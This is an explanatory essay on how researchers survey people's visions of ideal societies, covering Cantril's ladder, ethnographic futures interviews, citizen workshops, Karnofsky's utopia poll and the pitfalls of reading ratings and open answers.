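# Surveying people's visions of utopia: methods, sampling and the limits of the results

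## What a survey of ideal societies tries to measure

In a survey of ideal societies, researchers ask people what kind of society or future they would most like to see. Some interviewers ask an open question and record the answer in the respondent's own words. Others ask people to rate or rank ready-made descriptions of futures, or goals from a list. Psychologists run these surveys to learn how ideals affect political behaviour, and pollsters run them to learn what the public hopes for. More recently, AI companies have run them to learn what people want from AI. Large international surveys of this kind go back to the late 1950s. The main difficulty, then and now, is that one answer can be evidence of several different things.

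A hospital cleaner in her fifties might answer a question about her ideal society like this: "Everyone could see a doctor the same week. Nobody would have to work more than four days. People would know their neighbours again, and my kids could afford to live near me. It won't happen though, it's all going the other way."

The respondent's remark about her children is a wish for herself, while her remark about doctors is a wish for society, since it includes people she will never meet. "It won't happen" is a forecast, and she can believe it and still hold those wishes. The four-day week could be a policy preference, in which case she would vote for a law that caps working hours. It could also just be a picture of a less tiring life, and she might oppose the law once someone explained how it would affect her pay. What she says about neighbours may reflect a deeper value, such as company, safety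 or belonging, that a quite different arrangement would serve equally well. A researcher who wants her deeper values is looking for something like *reflective endorsement*, meaning what a person would still accept after more information, argument and time, and a paragraph typed in two minutes is weak evidence of that.

If a question combines these, researchers can't separate them afterwards, however carefully they read the answers. A researcher who wants only one of them has to ask for it specifically.

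Psychologists define a *utopia* as an ideal or best possible society that people hope or wish for. The society need not be feasible, and "ideal" need not mean "as much as possible of everything". In *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, Kashima and Fernando review work by Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, who asked people in 9 countries and then in 27 to rate their ideal society from 0 to 100 on qualities such as friendliness, freedom and technological advance. The combined score ranged from about 61 in South Korea to about 84 in Mexico. Kashima and Fernando conclude that no national group wanted the maximum. That is plausible, although the averages would also be lower if some people avoided the ends of any rating scale.

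A *vision* is a person's description or endorsement of a whole society or future as ideal, or as much better than the present. The cleaner's paragraph is a vision. A *property* is a single feature of a future, such as "no hunger" or a doctor within the week, judged separately from the whole. Adding up properties does not give a vision, because someone can endorse every property on a list and still not want to live in the society that has them all. A survey proposal from 2019, *Preferences for the long-term future [an abandoned research idea]*, describes an apparent tendency for people to recoil from futures that maximise the things they claim to value and remove everything else.

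### Wishes and forecasts

Wishes and forecasts are the easiest of these to confuse, because both answer questions about "the future". In 2022 the Australian pollster Peter Lewis used the Essential poll to ask people for a forecast of whether life would be better or worse for humanity in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. OscarD (2022), in *Australians are pessimistic about longterm future (n=1050)*, reported that more people expected life to be worse than better at all four dates. For 10,000 years ahead, 35% expected it to be worse, 20% expected it to be better and 45% were unsure.

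The answers measure what respondents expect rather than what they want. Someone who chose "worse" may have a good society in mind but think it unlikely, and two people who chose "better" may be looking forward to opposite things. OscarD inferred that the idea of a steadily improving world has perhaps not spread far beyond intellectual circles, which is the right kind of inference because it concerns expectations. Even so, "pessimistic" describes only some of the sample. The largest group at 10,000 years declined to guess what would happen, but they may still have clear wishes about it.

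EveryGen, a coalition that campaigns for a Future Generations Act in Australia, asked more than 1,000 people there what they would like to see improve over the next 10 to 20 years. The top answers were health care, the wellbeing of young people and jobs, according to the Australian National University's *Australians want policies with long-term vision for the sake of future generations*. Neither these answers nor the Essential poll's results could have been predicted from the other.

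Forecast questions are common and their results are fairly consistent. ANU's *Most Australians believe life was better 50 years ago* reports that 58.5% of respondents expect life to be worse in 50 years. In Denmark, 24% of people expect their descendants to have better lives than their own and 32% expect worse, according to Farsight, a magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. Numbers like these often appear in discussions of what the public "hopes" for, but they measure only what people expect.

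Wishes and forecasts do affect each other, though. A respondent may limit a wish to what seems achievable, and the English word "hope" encourages this because it mixes wanting with expecting. Forecasts can also prompt wishes. Kashima and Fernando report that people in different cultures expect roughly the same future, in which society grows more competent but less warm and benevolent. Someone who expects this may make warmth central to their ideal society because it seems to be declining, when they might not otherwise have mentioned it.

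### Cantril's ladder and what came after

Early attempts to ask people what they wanted were haphazard. According to Limn's *The Origins of Happiness*, the British group Mass-Observation sent out leaflets in Bolton in 1938 asking for definitions of happiness, and the replies were charming but laborious to tabulate. In 1946 a pollster asked Canadians which era they would rather live in, and 57% chose the present while 13% chose a hundred years in the future.

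The American social scientist Hadley Cantril found a way to keep the respondent's own words and still end up with a number. He published the results in 1965 and called his method the Self-Anchoring Striving Scale. Easterlin (1974), in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?*, reproduces the questions and the instructions to interviewers. The interview went like this:

1. The interviewer asks what the respondent wishes and hopes for, and what life would be like if the future turned out as well as it could. The interviewer may prompt ("What is missing for you to be happy?") and must ask "Anything else?"
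2. The interviewer asks the same about fears and worries, with the future in the worst possible light.
3. The interviewer shows a picture of a ladder numbered from 0 to 10. The top is the best possible life for the respondent, the bottom the worst. Moving a finger rapidly up and down the ladder, the interviewer asks where the respondent stands now.
4. The respondent also places his or her past and expected future on the ladder.
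5. The respondent goes through hopes, fears and ladder positions for the country as well.

*Study Cantril (1965)*, in the World Database of Happiness, records that the United States wording for the fifth step put "your greatest hopes" for the country at the top and "your worst fears" at the bottom. The scale is "self-anchoring" because each respondent defines both ends.

The whole procedure is an *elicitation*, a way for a researcher to draw a vision or preference from a respondent. Cantril used it on a scale that few have matched since. His interviewers spoke face to face with 18,653 adults in 14 countries: Brazil, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Egypt, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Poland, the United States, West Germany and Yugoslavia. Translators put the questions into 26 languages, and often a second translator translated them back into English so that the team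 could compare the result with the original.

Cantril then sorted the free answers into categories. Researchers call this *coding*, and they write the rules for it in a codebook. In the United States, 65% of people named an economic hope for themselves, 48% a hope about health and 47% one about family. Only 5% named a hope that Cantril classed as social and 2% a political one. The shares add up to more than 100% because people could name several hopes. The pattern held across the twelve countries that Easterlin tabulates. The share of respondents who named economic hopes ranged from 60% in the Philippines to 95% in the Dominican Republic, and the share who named social hopes ranged from 1% in Brazil to 14% in Nigeria.

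Cantril had asked these people about their own lives, so their answers don't show how much they cared about society. When he asked about their country, he needed a different set of categories. The World Database of Happiness lists social justice, discrimination, education, housing, land reform and public health under the category for social matters alone. The national half of the study is less famous, but it is more relevant to ideal societies.

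The ladder score itself is even less informative about ideals. The average was 6.6 in the United States and 1.6 in the Dominican Republic, in the figures that the World Database of Happiness takes from Easterlin. These scores measure how far people felt they were from the best life they could imagine, but not what that life was. Easterlin defends comparing them on the ground that voters also judge candidates by differing criteria and pollsters still compare the totals. That is a fair defence for happiness, his subject, but not for ideals, since two people on step 5 may want incompatible things.

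The Gallup World Poll still asks for a number on the ladder, but in the version that Limn quotes, the interviewer doesn't first ask about hopes and fears. Respondents now have to define "best possible life" silently, and the ladder image seems to affect how they do it. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) analysed the words of 1,581 British adults and varied the ladder image and the labels at its ends. Their main finding is the paper's title, *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*. A *framing effect* is a change in answers that comes from how a question is presented, when the thing it asks about stays the same.

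*Images of the World in the Year 2000* (Ornauer and colleagues, 1976) is a study of ten nations. A named year gives all respondents the same date to think about, which "your future" does not, and the world is a broader subject than a person's life or country. An image of the year 2000 can be a hope, a fear or an expectation, so the distinction between wish and forecast applies here too.

Psychological research on utopian thinking dates from 2018, when Fernando, Burden and colleagues published a questionnaire, the Utopianism Scale. One part measures how inclined people are to imagine an ideal society, and the other measures how dangerous they think it is to imagine one. Later work included experiments on motivation and a four-country study that grouped visions into *profiles*, types of vision shared by respondents who gave similar answers.

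### Criticism, change and compensation

These psychologists started from the work of the sociologist Ruth Levitas, who distinguished three functions of utopian thinking. In *criticism*, people find fault with their present society by comparing it with the ideal. In *change*, they treat the ideal as a goal and try to move society towards it. In *compensation*, they take comfort in the ideal as an escape from a world they do not expect to change.

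The distinction affects how to read an answer. If the cleaner has just waited three weeks for an appointment, her line about doctors may be a complaint expressed as an ideal. It is then good evidence about the health service but weaker evidence about her priorities for a society designed from scratch. If she is consoling herself, the four-day week is a daydream, and she may have no interest in campaigning for it. Her vision begins to resemble a policy preference only if she treats it as a goal, and even then she has not considered what she would give up for it.

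The functions also overlap within a person. In two American samples and one British sample, Fernando, Burden and colleagues found that people who scored high on utopianism were less satisfied with their society and more willing to act to change it, but also scored higher on escapism. So a researcher can't separate reformers from escapists by asking respondents how often they imagine a better world.

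The content of a vision also does not determine its function. Kashima and Fernando use the sociologist Karl Mannheim's older distinction between utopias, which challenge the existing order, and ideologies, which protect it. Their example is the free-market programme of the Mont Pèlerin Society, a group of liberal economists and thinkers. In the 1950s the programme was far from prevailing policy and could have passed for utopian; decades later, critics describe much the same programme as a defence of the status quo. Two survey respondents could therefore write identical paragraphs about free markets, one to attack their society and the other to praise it.

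### The choices behind every survey

Survey designers must decide whose vision to collect. The *target population* is the people the researchers want to make a claim about, and it may differ from the people they actually reach. Cantril wanted to survey the adults of each country, but his Cuban sample came only from cities and his Indian sample had too few women, according to the archive record of his data, *Pattern of Human Concerns Data, 1957-1963* (Cantril, 2006). Researchers can also ask respondents about other people's visions. For *The American Aspirations Index*, a survey from the first days of the Biden administration, the think tank Populace asked Americans for their own priorities for the country's long-term future and for what they believed most others would prioritise. Answers to the second question are beliefs about public opinion and can be wrong.

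A survey also has to specify its object, which can be a life, a country or the world, taken whole or property by property. Cantril's results show how much depends on this choice. The survey should also specify whom the society should be good for. The cleaner wrote "everyone", and she might have meant her town, her country or all of humanity, but she probably wasn't thinking of people born in 300 years. If the question leaves this open, respondents will answer different questions, and the researcher will not know who answered which.

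The date given in the question changes what people can sensibly answer. When asked about a society ten to twenty years away, people mentioned health care and jobs, which involve repairing existing institutions. When asked about life in ten thousand years, nearly half of the Essential sample would not guess whether it would be better. Asking for the "best possible society" with no date leaves people free to redesign everything, but their answers then have no connection to a decision that somebody has to make.

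Researchers should decide how the results will be used before they make the other choices, which depend on it. Cantril's institute, which the CIA funded through the Rockefeller Foundation according to Limn, studied public opinion as a tool of statecraft. For that purpose, it was useful to know what a population feared and wanted at the time. A psychologist who wants to know whether imagining a utopia motivates people to act can work with visions that are naive or impossible. A government choosing between hospitals and housing needs to know what people would give up.

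*Value learning* requires more of the answers than any of these. It means giving an AI system its aims by inferring what people value from evidence, instead of writing the aims down in full. Such a system might act in circumstances that no respondent had pictured, so its designers would want something close to reflective endorsement. The 2019 proposal favoured surveying people about the long-term future, but it also raised doubts that apply here. The far future may be so unfamiliar that present preferences have no bearing on the options that arise. Those preferences may also rest on intuitions that make sense only in present conditions, and framing effects may be strongest when people judge such vast and strange options.

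## Asking people to describe a good society in their own words

When people describe a good society in their own words, they can raise things the researcher had not thought of. Their answers depend on how long the questioning lasts, whether anyone follows up, and who else is in the room. Researchers mostly use an open survey question, a long interview or a group workshop. A respondent may spend a few minutes on a survey question or two days at a workshop.

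### The open survey question

Researchers give every respondent the same prompt, such as "Describe the society you would most like to live in thirty years from now". Respondents type or speak their answers, and some researchers set a minimum length. The researchers then code the answers without contacting respondents again.

Since everyone answers the same question, researchers can count how many people mention housing or health and compare groups. The method is also cheap. In 2020, 34 British adults took part in an online exercise of this kind for £2 each. They imagined what life would ideally be like in fifty years and answered six questions about topics such as supply, the structure of society, the body and the spirit. Each answer had to be at least 500 characters long, and the average was 103 words. The organisers collected about 21,000 words for less than £70 in payments. Most of the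 work in such a project is reading and sorting the text afterwards.

Those answers also show the method's weaknesses. The participants wrote a lot about equality but seldom proposed a way to achieve it, and when they did, they tended to borrow a current proposal such as a universal basic income. Although the instructions asked for an ideal, many people started forecasting. One predicted that people would tire of advanced technology and might go back to sending letters for the novelty. That could be a wish, a guess or a joke. An interviewer could have asked which, but a survey with fixed questions doesn't allow follow-up.

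What people leave out is also hard to interpret. The hospital cleaner from the previous section didn't mention peace, perhaps because her country is not at war and she takes it for granted. The share of respondents who mention something is therefore best read as a minimum for the share who want it. Someone who writes 200 words will also appear in more categories than someone who writes 20, whether or not she wants more things. Asking about several areas separately, as the British exercise did, reduces the gaps. But then everyone writes about the spirit because the researcher brought it up, and the researcher can't tell who would have thought of it unprompted.

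Candy and Kornet (2019), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, describe *1-888-FUTURES*, an art and design project from the mid-2010s that is an extreme case of interpreting answers without follow-up. Members of the public rang a free number and left a voicemail about their dream for the future, along with a postal address. People at a workshop in Los Angeles each received a random recording, made an object that might exist in the future it described, and posted it to the caller. The designers wanted this free interpretation, but in a survey it is a problem, because whoever reads a short answer has to fill in what is missing, and respondents rarely get to see the interpretation and object to it.

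### The long interview

The anthropologist Robert Textor devised an interview that deals with several of these problems. He first used it in 1977 and called it Ethnographic Futures Research. *A Handbook on Ethnographic Futures Research* (Textor, 1980) describes it as ethnography adapted to the study of the future. Ethnography is the close study of how a group of people live and think, largely by spending time with them and asking them questions. The interviewer asks people which changes in their society they want, which they fear and which they expect.

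Textor, in his *Introduction* to a collection of Margaret Mead's writings on the future, sets out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The interviewer settles which society the interview is about and how far ahead to look. Textor preferred a range of about five to twenty-five years.
2. The interviewee describes an optimistic future. The interviewer works through a list of areas, such as population, energy, law, education and religion, and asks for more detail without suggesting answers.
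3. The interviewee describes a pessimistic future, with the same kind of follow-up.
4. The interviewee describes the future that he or she thinks most probable.
5. The interviewer writes a summary from the tape, and the interviewee corrects and approves it.

This can take an hour, or more than ten hours over several sittings.

Asking for three futures separates what people want from what they expect. The cleaner can put "It won't happen though" in her most probable future, and doesn't have to make her optimistic future less ambitious because of it. Textor requires only that the optimistic future be possible, and considers a scenario worth having even if the interviewee gives it a 5% or 10% chance.

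Mitchell and Gillis (2006), in *Perceptions of Extension's Desirable Future and the Role of IT*, applied the method to the service through which Washington State University brings education and research to local communities. They interviewed six of its leaders about the year 2020, for an average of two and a half hours each. The leaders first looked back fifteen years, to when the World Wide Web had only just been invented, and named what had changed things since. They then imagined 100 possible futures, ranked from the most feared (1) to the most desired (100), and described number 85 as their optimistic future and number 15 as their pessimistic one. Finally, they described the most probable future, compared it with the other two, and explained what people could do before 2020 to make the optimistic one more likely.

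In the interviews, the leaders qualified their answers in ways that people seldom do in a survey box. Most accepted that the service could work for private interests to raise money, as long as its work for the public remained a much higher priority. The researchers therefore learned both what the leaders wanted and what compromises they would accept.

Positions 85 and 15 were meant to keep the interviewees realistic, which is sensible for an organisation making plans. In a study of ideal societies, the same rule would exclude the fifteen best futures, including the ideal. A researcher could ask interviewees to describe position 100 first and then position 85, to see what they give up when told to be realistic.

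The study also shows how a researcher's choices can shape the answers in a long interview. All six leaders described information technology as a key means of better communication, but Mitchell and Gillis had picked early adopters and asked them to emphasise its role. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what the service's staff in general wanted. Mitchell and Gillis call the project a demonstration and say that a full study would need many more people.

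The main obstacle to that is the time it takes. A thousand interviews at two and a half hours each would take 2,500 hours, not counting the time to write summaries, although AI companies have begun to have models conduct interviews, which reduces the staff time needed. Textor also says that the quality of the result depends on the interviewee's knowledge and imagination as well as the interviewer's skill. That tempts researchers to choose impressive people. In 1988 Textor and three collaborators used the method with just one man, the Thai physicist and former education minister Sippanondha Ketudat, and the interviews became a book about the future of Thailand. Interviews with one man can't show what Thais in general wanted, though they may have made a better book than a thousand short answers would have.

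Other researchers have altered the method. In personal interviews about life twenty years ahead, the designer Maggie Greyson asks for a fourth, "unexpected" future and builds rough objects from some of the futures with the interviewee. Kelly Kornet interviewed environmental activists from heavily polluted places, made objects from the futures they hoped for and feared, and exhibited them in Toronto, where some of the activists responded. Candy and Kornet say the aim was to open the subject to a wider audience. Survey researchers could also use such objects to check that they have understood people correctly. People may approve a written summary because it sounds reasonable, and notice only when they see a mocked-up law or shop sign that it isn't what they meant. For the next stage, *Integrating ethnographic futures research with critical realism and grounded theory* proposes analysing the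 interviews with grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from what people said, to preserve the interviewees' own view of the future.

### Probing from means to ends

People first answer with whatever comes to mind, which is often something recent, familiar or already in the news. Textor illustrates what follow-up questions can do by imagining an interview with himself in 1958 about how Thais would use computers by 1983. At first he says that computers will probably become more common and have some effect, but he isn't sure how. When the interviewer encourages him to speculate, he suggests that the census bureau, other large government bodies and perhaps some big banks will use them. The interviewer then asks whether many middle-class families will have a computer at home, and he says no. The question would have seemed absurd to him because the computers he knew filled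 air-conditioned rooms and had their own staff.

The gentle follow-up drew out details that Textor could supply but hadn't thought to offer. The bold one went beyond what he could imagine, and if he had said yes, the idea would have been the interviewer's. Textor made up this conversation decades later, so it is only an illustration, and it concerns a forecast rather than a wish. An interviewer who probes a wish is also trying to find out what the person wants it for.

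If an interviewer asks the cleaner what a four-day week would allow, she might say that she would have one day when she wasn't exhausted. Asked what she would do with it, she might say that she would see her children and have time to stop and talk to people on her street. She wants the shorter week for rest and company, which a less physical job or a shorter journey to work might provide as well as a law on hours would. This kind of questioning, which market researchers call laddering, gives evidence of the value behind an apparent policy preference.

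Interviewers can ask "What would that allow?" too many times. The question assumes that there is always a further purpose. A cleaner who says she wants to know her neighbours may want that for its own sake, and if the interviewer keeps pressing, she may invent a reason to be polite. The answers also become more general each time the question is repeated. Most people will agree that they want health, security and company, so these answers may be true but don't help anyone choose between two societies.

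A good interviewer also asks people who name an abstract goal to describe it in practice. Many of the British participants started with equality, which is already an end, so the interviewer had to ask what an equal society would look like on an ordinary working day. Textor's rule against directing the interviewee exists because a follow-up question can suggest an answer. An interviewer can avoid this by asking "What would that allow?" instead of "Would that give you more time with your family?"

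Probing makes answers harder to compare, because two respondents who said the same thing at first may get different follow-ups. Researchers can limit this by writing the follow-ups in advance and fixing how many each person gets. They should also keep the first answer separate from the probed one, because the first is better evidence of what is already on someone's mind, while the probed one is better evidence of what they care about when prompted to think. Neither amounts to reflective endorsement, since neutral follow-ups don't give respondents new information or opposing arguments. Researchers could test how much probing changes people's answers by giving the follow-ups to a random half of a sample, and I would want to see that done before treating probed answers as the truer ones.

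### The group workshop

In a workshop, people usually begin by writing their own ideas on notes. The group then sorts the notes into clusters, names the themes, discusses them and writes a joint description. Organisers choose this method when they want a description that the group can put forward together.

CIVISTI, a research project funded by the European Union, asked citizens for their visions of the future in order to find new topics for EU research policy. It ran in Denmark, Austria, Finland, Malta, Bulgaria, Hungary and the Flemish part of Belgium. The panels first met in May or June 2009, and about 175 citizens produced 69 visions, according to CIVISTI. Sotoudeh and Gudowsky, writing about their experience with the method, describe the citizen panel as highly heterogeneous. A mixed panel brings in a range of lives and opinions, but it doesn't represent a country the way a random sample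 can.

CIVISTI reports that two research groups, one in Bulgaria and one in Finland, then independently analysed the content of all 69 visions. Experts and stakeholders used a set of criteria to turn the visions into possible priorities for research programmes. In the last step CIVISTI lists, the citizens met again to check the experts' recommendations and say which mattered most. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, the work was intended for the EU's next research programme, which became Horizon 2020.

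CIMULACT, a later EU project, followed a similar plan with more people. More than 1,000 citizens in 30 countries produced 179 visions, which citizens, experts and others used to write research topics for Horizon 2020. Starting from visions lets people contribute to research policy by describing the life they would like, since nobody can brief them on technologies that don't exist yet.

CIVISTI produced about one vision for every two or three citizens, and CIMULACT about one for every six. Participants wrote the visions together, so they had to combine their individual pictures before an expert saw them. The experts then changed the visions again. For example, if a group describes a town where people know their neighbours, an expert who has to produce a research topic might propose a study of online platforms for local communities. That topic is related to the vision, but the group might dislike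 it. CIVISTI's second meeting was a safeguard because citizens could object, but a citizen can approve of a recommendation without thinking that it captures what she originally wanted.

There is some evidence that the citizens influenced CIMULACT's topics. Researchers compared the topics with expert reports and found considerable differences in direction and focus. They compared only topics that the expert reports also covered well enough, so the differences weren't just due to new subjects. But experts had also helped write the CIMULACT topics, and the comparison can't separate the experts' influence from the citizens'.

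### A workshop on openness in AI

In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop on how far AI developers should let others see, use and change their systems. The organisers invited people for their knowledge and let them nominate others. The 75 people who registered were mostly specialists, and most lived in the United States. About 55% came from universities, 20% from civil society or nonprofits, 15% from industry and 9% from government.

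The first day consisted of talks and panels. On the second, participants worked in groups of seven to nine. The organisers had mixed the groups in advance and kept them together for three sessions. The first session opened with the prompt "Imagine it's ten years from now: picture the world you want to live in." Participants described what that world would be like, which values it would rest on and what part AI would play. They then worked backwards to what would have to happen first, a technique called *backcasting*. In the second session they turned the visions into actions, and in the third into research questions.

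The groups had very similar visions. They wanted social and economic justice, human connection, democratic government, control over their own lives and data, and a sustainable environment. But the actions they proposed conflicted. One group wrote that openness "is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and also that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalised communities. Elsewhere in the notes, one proposal would give developers of open systems legal protection, while another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm.

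Laddering produces the same pattern, in which people agree on ends but disagree about means. A researcher who asks only about the vision will therefore overestimate how much people agree. Even people who shared a professional interest in openness disagreed about what to do, which strengthens the point. However, their visions may have been alike partly because the organisers had invited people with similar concerns and given them a day of talks beforehand.

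The shared vision was also partly the researchers' work, because Smith and colleagues assembled it afterwards from photographs of the notes and records of the discussions. They state that the results don't necessarily reflect the views of individual participants. The researcher who led the analysis had helped to run the workshop. The paper is therefore good evidence of which themes came up repeatedly, but it doesn't show that any participant would have endorsed the final text.

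### What discussion adds and what it suppresses

A discussion can give people reasons they hadn't considered. Someone who wants all training data to be public may hear that publishing it can expose people who never consented, while someone who wants it closed may hear that open data could help build systems that work in neglected languages. The workshop's notes include both kinds of concern. People who hear them have to decide what they would give up to get what they want, a decision that someone answering a survey alone can avoid.

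The evidence that discussion itself exposed the conflicts is weaker than it first appears. Smith and colleagues seldom saw participants openly disagree, and found most of the conflicts afterwards by comparing proposals that couldn't easily coexist. The move from describing a vision to proposing actions exposed the conflicts. One person can make that move in an interview, as Mitchell and Gillis's interviewees did when they explained how to make their optimistic future more likely.

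Smith and colleagues report that discussion groups sometimes avoided technical detail so that everyone could keep up, which frustrated some participants. The researchers thought avoiding detail encouraged broader reflection on values, and it may have. But it also pushes a group towards general statements, which leave out the details that an unusual vision often depends on.

The larger worry is that working in a group may hide dissent. A participant who wants a society without cities may decide that it isn't worth arguing for in front of eight strangers. If she does write it down, the group may file her note under "environment", where nobody can tell it from a wish for more parks. Smith and colleagues chose not to seek consensus because earlier research had found that seeking it suppresses minority views and conflicting interests. Their workshop couldn't test this because it had no comparable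 participants who worked alone or were told to agree.

Organisers can have everyone write a vision alone before and after the discussion, and keep both versions alongside the group's. A change between the two private versions suggests that the discussion persuaded someone. If a person's private vision stays the same but is missing from the group's text, the group has left it out.

The choice between the procedures depends on what the researcher wants to learn.

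| Purpose | Suitable procedure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count what people mention without prompting | One open question, put to many people in the same words | Researchers take silence for indifference |
| Separate wishes from forecasts | Interview that asks for optimistic, pessimistic and most probable futures | A demand for realism cuts off the ideal |
| Find the ends behind a wish | Interview with neutral follow-ups written in advance | People invent reasons, or reach ends so general that everyone shares them |
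| Collect unusual visions | Private writing or interviews, before any discussion | Short answers leave too much to the reader |
| Produce a vision or agenda that a group can put forward | Workshop, with a later meeting to check what experts made of it | Dissent disappears from the joint text |
| Find where agreement breaks down | Workshop or interview that reasons back from the vision to actions | Researchers mistake agreement on ends for agreement on policy |

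## Asking people to rate or choose among ready-made futures

Researchers who read open answers have to guess what respondents left out. They can avoid much of this by writing the futures themselves and asking people only to judge them. Everyone then responds to the same words, and the answers are numbers that need no coding. But respondents can't raise anything the researcher hasn't thought of.

There are four main formats. Suppose the hospital cleaner took part in each of them:

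- She reads a paragraph about a whole society and rates it from 1 to 5. Researchers learn how much she likes it compared with other descriptions, but not which sentence put her off.
- She rates single properties, such as "everyone can see a doctor within a week". Researchers learn which changes she would welcome one at a time, though she is free to give every property a 5.
- She states an ideal level, for example by marking how much freedom she wants on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers learn whether she wants as much as possible or would stop short of the maximum.
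- She chooses between two societies, each better than the other in some respects. Researchers learn what she would give up. If they vary the features of the societies at random, they are running a *conjoint experiment*.

Some pollsters ask people to pick three hopes from a list. Respondents have to leave some hopes out, but the pollsters don't tell them what people would have to give up to achieve any of them.

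### Karnofsky's poll of utopias

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a poll in which people rated whole utopias. He had hoped to find social scientists who studied which descriptions appeal to which people. The only relevant field he found, utopian studies, grew out of literary criticism, and nearly everything in its main anthology, Claeys and Sargent's *Utopia Reader*, comes from fiction. Most of the utopias in it were very old and did not appeal to him. For the poll, he took the most appealing ones and added some he wrote himself.

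He then surveyed several hundred people through Positly, which recruits paid participants for online studies. He also calls the exercise Mechanical Turk polling, after Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents rated the descriptions on a five-point scale, and none averaged as high as 4.

The best-scoring text described a society set up to give people freedom. People can do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with someone else's life. They can buy and sell anything, and they choose their own daily activities and their children's education. Thanks to technology and wealth, everyone can afford whatever they want, and everyone feels happy and has strong friendships. The text reminded Karnofsky of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines people moving freely between communities and founding new ones if they are unhappy. A "government-focused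 utopia" that Karnofsky had written scored very badly.

This surprised him, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. It also makes the result more interesting, since a win for free buying and selling in a right-leaning sample might have reflected little more than party loyalty. Still, the respondents were people who take paid online surveys, and the general public might rank the texts differently. A commenter on *The long term future*, another attitude survey that used Positly, said that a nationally representative sample would have been more useful for finding out what people currently think. Karnofsky's result also applies only to the paragraphs he tested, and someone who believed in government-run societies might have written a more attractive one.

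A utopia can average below 4 even if many people love it. If 70% of respondents gave one utopia 5 and 30% gave it 1, it would average 3.8, the same as another that 80% gave 4 and 20% gave 3. The first has passionate supporters and a large group who would hate living there, while most people find the second fairly pleasant. Anyone looking for a future that people could share needs to see how many chose 1 or 2, as well as the average.

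### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks the scores were low because utopias are hard to describe, and that detailed ones tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. He thinks a very good society may still be possible.

Descriptions of utopia sound dull because they lack conflict. People find meaning in challenges, and they form friendships by struggling through things together or by joking, often at someone's expense. A description of a society without serious problems seems to leave little room for any of this.

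Ready-made futures sound homogeneous because a concrete description has to include how people live, and any particular way of life appeals to only a small part of the population. Readers imagine everyone living that way and suspect that somebody is forcing people to do it.

These futures seem alien because people value many things in their present lives that they can't name. A few paragraphs can't include them all, so something seems to be missing. Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago, although he thinks today's world is probably much better than theirs.

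Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Its members work about four hours a day, choose where to work, and spend the rest of their time on art, chess, tennis and other interests. He finds that nearly every sentence in a summary of the book sounds like an improvement for most people. But when he pictures the whole community, he imagines fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

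An author can avoid some of this by being abstract. The winning text in the poll didn't describe an ordinary day, so readers could assume they would keep whatever they liked about their own lives. Karnofsky adds that abstract utopias are hard to picture and so not very compelling, which may be why even the winner scored below 4.

His account fits the ranking, but the ratings can't confirm it because respondents didn't explain them. Much of his evidence is his own reaction to books. A researcher could test whether dullness is the problem by writing two versions of the same utopia, one with added rivalry, failure and quarrels, and showing each to a random half of the sample. If he is right, the people who read the version with added conflict should rate it higher.

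*What if AI development goes well*, a post about ideal ways to govern AI, cites the poll to support the idea that a utopia could leave people free to choose how they live. A reader replied that people might value that freedom mainly because nobody in the text is short of anything. The reader noted that a shorter version of the text, without the ending about happiness, wealth and fulfilment, had still come third. The other texts in the top five emphasised abundance, and even the shorter version implied it, since people who can do "whatever you want" presumably have the means.

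The third place suggests that freedom has some appeal without an explicit promise of wealth, but how much is unclear because the shorter version also left out happiness and friendship. To separate freedom from plenty, a researcher would need four otherwise identical texts: one with both, one with only freedom, one with only plenty and one with neither. The freedom-only text would have to state that some people can't afford what they want. If adding freedom raises the score much more when there is plenty, the reader is right that freedom's appeal depends on plenty. Karnofsky's explanation could also be right, since being vague about daily life and promising wealth can both raise a text's score.

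### From single properties to a whole society

Respondents in the same survey also rated individual properties. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher, although no whole description reached 4.

Part of the gap probably arises because people who rate a single property imagine the rest of the society for themselves. Karnofsky offers what he calls a maximally conservative utopia, which is exactly like today's world except that cancer doesn't exist. It is hard to object to, since people keep their homes, jobs and families. A respondent who rates "no one goes hungry" can likewise picture today's world with that one change, brought about however she likes. One person may think of higher wages and another of free food from the state. Both give it a 5, but if either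 society were described in full, one of them would rate it lower.

All three properties also describe the absence of something bad. A whole utopia has to include what people do with their time once hunger and war have gone, and people's tastes differ on that. A fairer comparison would include positive properties taken from the utopias, such as "people can sell anything". If those score low, particular sentences may have caused the low ratings of the whole descriptions. If they score high and the whole still scores low, the problem is the combination.

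Even when most people want each property of a future, few may want all of them together. Suppose researchers test ten properties and 90% of people want each one. If the same 10% object every time, 90% want all ten. If the objections are unrelated to each other, the share who want all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each person objects to exactly one property, with a different tenth of the sample objecting each time, nobody wants all ten. The separate results for each property are the same in all three cases, so researchers can tell the cases apart only by checking how each person answered all ten questions.

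Karnofsky describes a range of utopias, from his conservative utopia to a world where everyone is in a state of maximum pleasure at all times, which he expects most people to reject. In between is a world where nobody needs to work for food or medical care, people make and enjoy art and games far more ambitious than today's, and jealousy, competition and inequality survive. A more radical version adds much greater calm and much less suffering. He offers these versions to help readers find a balance and did not poll people on them. A researcher who did so could see where approval starts to fall, and whether it falls at the same point for everyone.

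### How much of a good thing people want

A rating of 5 for "more freedom" doesn't specify how much more. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested the common assumption that people would choose the highest possible level of anything good if nothing stood in their way.

The researchers first questioned 2,392 adults in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. Their second study covered 27 countries. The paper's abstract gives a sample of 6,239 people for this study, but 5,650 remained after the researchers removed those who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check. An online panel company recruited both samples.

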